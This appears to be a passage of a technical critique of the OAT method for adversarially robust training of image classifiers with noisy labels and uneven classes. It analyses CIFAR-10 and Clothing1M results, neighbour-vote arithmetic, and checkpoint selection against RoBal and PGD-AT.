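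If the classes are made uneven before the label noise is added, oversampling barely reduces the imbalance. Airplanes would still make up about 23% of the entries and trucks about 3%, because most of the copied images labelled "truck" show something else, and more of them show airplanes than trucks. But 40% of trucks would have the correct label instead of 13%, which should help the oracle recognise the few trucks in the data. It would take an experiment to find out which effect matters more, and Li and colleagues tested only the order that lets oversampling restore the balance.

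The more realistic order depends on how people collect the data. If photographers rarely encounter some animals and annotators then make mistakes, the true classes are uneven before any labels are wrong. A dataset built from web searches is closer to OAT's tests, because the search term supplies the label and the number of results determines how many images get that label. Karthik and colleagues cite two such datasets, WebVision, which has about 20% wrong labels and a ratio of about 0.04, and Landmarks, a collection of photographs of famous places, which has about 75% wrong labels and a ratio near 0.0001. A noise rate of 0.8 is therefore not far outside the range of real data.

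The order in which imbalance and noise are introduced may also explain some odd results in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues, who developed Robust Logit Adjustment, describe first making the true classes uneven, then adding noise that roughly preserves the class ratio. At a ratio of 0.01, their accuracy was 86.39% with 20% noise and slightly higher, 86.71%, with 50%. They suggest that synthetic noise can reduce the imbalance, but under the procedure they describe, it cannot change the true class sizes and hardly changes the label counts.

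Their ablation is equally puzzling. The original noisy counts should have been nearly right, but with 50% noise, adjusting by them instead of the updated counts lowered accuracy to 44.30%, far below the 72.96% reached with no adjustment. Both results would make sense if the noise had been added first, since the true ratio would then be about 0.24 and an adjustment based on the noisy counts would be far too strong for the corrected labels. The published description does not support this reading, so it remains a guess.

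### The limit at 80% noise

At a noise rate of 0.8, OAT still works well on balanced CIFAR-10 but does increasingly badly as the labels become more uneven. Imbalance in the true classes can't be the reason, because their ratio is at least 0.7 in every case.

A likely cause is the copying problem in the oracle's neighbour vote, in which the copies of a mislabelled image vote for its wrong label. The table gives the expected votes among 200 neighbours for an automobile labelled "truck", assuming that all the neighbours show automobiles and the oracle has not yet replaced any labels. OAT's clean and AutoAttack accuracies are in percent.

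| Label ratio | Copies of each "truck" image | Votes for "automobile" | Votes for "truck" | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 19 | 82.24 | 48.14 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 38 | 27 | 78.18 | 42.26 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 36 | 36 | 70.51 | 34.47 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 30 | 63 | 54.68 | 26.56 |

The correct label wins the vote at a ratio of 0.1, ties at 0.05 and loses at 0.02, and OAT's accuracy drops at the same points. This only suggests a link, because the training set also shrinks from 50,000 to 13,996 images, leaving 20 correctly labelled trucks. Voting before oversampling would show how much of the drop comes from the oversampled copies.

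### Asymmetric noise

Li and colleagues call heavy asymmetric noise the main limitation of OAT. The table lists clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint on balanced CIFAR-10.

| Noise rate | PGD-AT | RoBal | OAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80.84 / 46.99 | 80.78 / 45.58 | 83.47 / 48.56 |
| 0.4 | 76.22 / 45.59 | 77.74 / 45.19 | 83.65 / 48.82 |
| 0.6 | 51.83 / 35.01 | 70.73 / 39.97 | 71.99 / 43.06 |

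OAT's clean accuracy hardly changes at a noise rate of 0.4 but drops by almost 12 points at 0.6. At that higher rate, RoBal comes within 1.3 points of OAT's clean accuracy.

At a noise rate of 0.6 within each affected class, most trucks are labelled "automobile", and a neighbour vote on the original images would favour the wrong label. Once the oracle becomes confident, it can also change the correctly labelled trucks to "automobile".

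OAT oversamples before the vote. At a noise rate of 0.6, 2,000 images are labelled "truck" and 8,000 are labelled "automobile", including 3,000 that are really trucks. Copying the "truck" images until there are 8,000 entries makes the expected vote among a truck's neighbours about 145 for "truck" and 55 for "automobile". The correct label should win, unless the oracle's features mix trucks and automobiles. The same calculation gives 156 to 44 at a noise rate of 0.4, so it does not predict a sudden failure between 0.4 and 0.6.

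RoBal's result fits this calculation. All the images labelled "truck" show trucks, but only three eighths of those labelled "automobile" show trucks. Logit adjustment by the given counts therefore favours the label "truck" for an image of a truck, which explains how RoBal could reach 70.73% while PGD-AT reached 51.83%.

The sudden failure probably comes from the cat and dog classes. Li and colleagues list cat to dog among their examples of asymmetric noise, but the usual version for CIFAR-10 also changes dogs to cats. If they used that version, both labels would still have 5,000 images each, and neither oversampling nor logit adjustment would favour the correct label. At a noise rate of 0.6, 60% of cats would be labelled "dog" and 60% of dogs "cat". This is the same as 40% noise with the two names exchanged, so no method could tell which name belongs to which animal without some trusted labels.

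The size of the loss supports this explanation. Cats and dogs make up a fifth of the test images, and networks already confuse them often, so swapping their labels should lower accuracy by somewhat less than 20 points. OAT's clean accuracy falls by 8 to 12 points between noise rates of 0.4 and 0.6 at every label ratio, including 1. Per-class accuracies would settle the question, but Li and colleagues report only averages.

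When asymmetric noise and imbalance occur together, OAT's advantage can almost disappear. At a label ratio of 0.02 and a noise rate of 0.6, OAT reaches 29.06% accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint, compared with 27.87% for RoBal. At the last checkpoint, OAT falls to 21.42%, below RoBal's 24.97%.

### Clothing1M

Li and colleagues also ran OAT on real label errors, using 100,000 images from Clothing1M. They shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels and used an attack radius of 4/255, half the usual value.

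| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 55.19 | 38.22 | 36.86 |
| OAT | 56.06 | 39.96 | 38.41 |

On Clothing1M, OAT gains 0.9 points of clean accuracy and 1.6 points under AutoAttack, which the paper calls a significant improvement. On CIFAR-10 with a label ratio of 0.1 and 40% noise, the gains over PGD-AT were 31 and 14 points. These synthetic settings are the closest to Clothing1M, which has about 38.5% wrong labels overall and, according to Karthik and colleagues, a ratio of slightly more than 0.2.

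The type of label error may explain part of the difference. Labels in Clothing1M come from the text around images on shopping websites, so a garment is more likely to be mislabeled as a similar one than as an unrelated one. These errors resemble asymmetric noise, and a group of similar images may share the same wrong label. The milder imbalance and the smaller attack radius could also matter. On this dataset, Li and colleagues compared OAT only with PGD-AT, so it is unclear whether the oracle helps more than a method that needs less computation, such as temporal ensembling.

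### How far to trust the comparison

Much of OAT's advantage on long-tailed data with correct labels depends on choosing the best checkpoint, which Li and colleagues did using the test set. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with correct labels.

| Imbalance ratio | RoBal, best | OAT, best | RoBal, last | OAT, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38.54 | 41.69 | 36.70 | 36.76 |
| 0.05 | 36.71 | 38.15 | 32.78 | 32.71 |
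| 0.02 | 32.01 | 31.33 | 29.17 | 24.60 |

At the end of training, OAT is no more robust than RoBal at the two milder ratios and clearly less robust at 0.02, although it has higher clean accuracy in all three cases. With heavy symmetric noise (60%) and a label ratio of 0.1, however, OAT's last checkpoint still reaches 39.66%, compared with 25.20% for RoBal, so early stopping can't account for that lead.

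The paper doesn't report how much its results vary between repeated runs. In their tests of RobustLT, Zhang and colleagues built each long-tailed dataset three times and reported standard deviations, which were mostly below 1 point on CIFAR. Judged by those deviations, differences of 20 points or more are probably too large to come from variation between runs, but differences of about a point, such as OAT's gain from noise at a ratio of 0.1, could be due to chance.

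PGD-AT's failure to converge at a ratio of 0.02 with correct labels is partly due to the training settings, since Yue and colleagues trained it on ResNet-18 at that ratio and got 26.75% under AutoAttack. In the same experiment, AT-BSL reached 29.48% without an oracle. OAT's 31.33% is about 5 points higher than PGD-AT's result. PGD-AT and TRADES might also converge at this ratio with noisy labels under other settings, but nobody seems to have tried.

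OAT remains competitive with newer methods when the labels are correct. At a ratio of 0.02, it reaches 35.50% accuracy under PGD-20 and 74.46% clean accuracy. Zhao and colleagues, who also used a small ResNet, report 35.31% and 71.80% for PGD-AT with CGRm. They trained for 110 epochs, while OAT was trained for 200, so the two results are best treated as equal. CGRm with adversarial weight perturbation reaches 40.70% under PGD-20 but has lower clean accuracy. OAT could presumably use weight perturbation too.

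No other group appears to have reproduced OAT's results with noisy labels and uneven classes together, or tested it on data whose true classes were uneven before the labels were corrupted. Li and colleagues released the first version of OAT in July 2023 and revised it that December. The RobustLT and CGRm papers, both from 2026, don't include OAT in their comparisons and use correct labels throughout. NRAT, by Chen and colleagues, deals with wrong labels but not with uneven classes.
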